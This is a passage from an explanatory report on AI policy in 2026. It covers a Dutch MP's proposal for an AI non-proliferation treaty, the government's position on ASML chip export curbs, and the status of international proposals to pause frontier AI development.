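The closest match in Dutch politics is a proposal by Laurens Dassen, an opposition MP from the pro-European party Volt. His parliamentary paper from May or June 2026, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, proposes a treaty modelled on the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, with bans on the most dangerous AI. Dassen wants middle-sized countries to start, because they are not in the AI race, and then bring in the United States and China. The Dutch government would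 work with ASML on ways to verify where powerful chips are and how they are being used. The proposal clearly overlaps with PauseAI's demands, but the ASML argument was already in circulation, so the overlap does not show that the protesters persuaded Dassen. The paper also shows that calls for regulation were rare in parliament, with only eight of the AI motions counted up to May 2026 asking for government regulation.

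The government has moved away from PauseAI's demand on ASML. Ministers accept export controls for national security but resist wider ones. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, while lobbying against a US bill to restrict ASML's sales to China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that by November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was telling MPs that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Parliament then wrote to the US Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

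The American bill concerns China, not superintelligence, so the Dutch government's opposition to it is not a considered rejection of PauseAI's proposal. But a government that fights limits on sales to one country is unlikely to impose conditions on every customer. Dutch critics of the government's AI policy do not necessarily want a pause either. The ZZD-coalitie, which campaigns for careful and caring digitalisation, objects that the latest national AI vision takes the expansion of AI for granted, but its main concerns are data centres, corporate influence and how much say citizens have.

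### An international pause in late 2026

There is no international agreement to pause the training of frontier AI and no sign of formal negotiations on one. The first three AI safety summits produced nothing binding, as PauseAI acknowledged in 2025. Companies have moved somewhat closer to the October 2023 demand that they back a pause in principle. The WeMove petition links to a July 2026 Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call for governments to pace AI progress. This is weaker than endorsing a pause, and it does not require either company to stop until governments act.

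Researchers have worked out what a treaty might contain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews existing proposals, including PauseAI's, and recommends a conditional treaty under which overseers could halt development if the risks became unacceptable. Governments would find this easier to accept than an immediate stop because they could sign it without agreeing that the danger had already arrived. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose prohibiting dangerous research as well. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. However, they also think that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.
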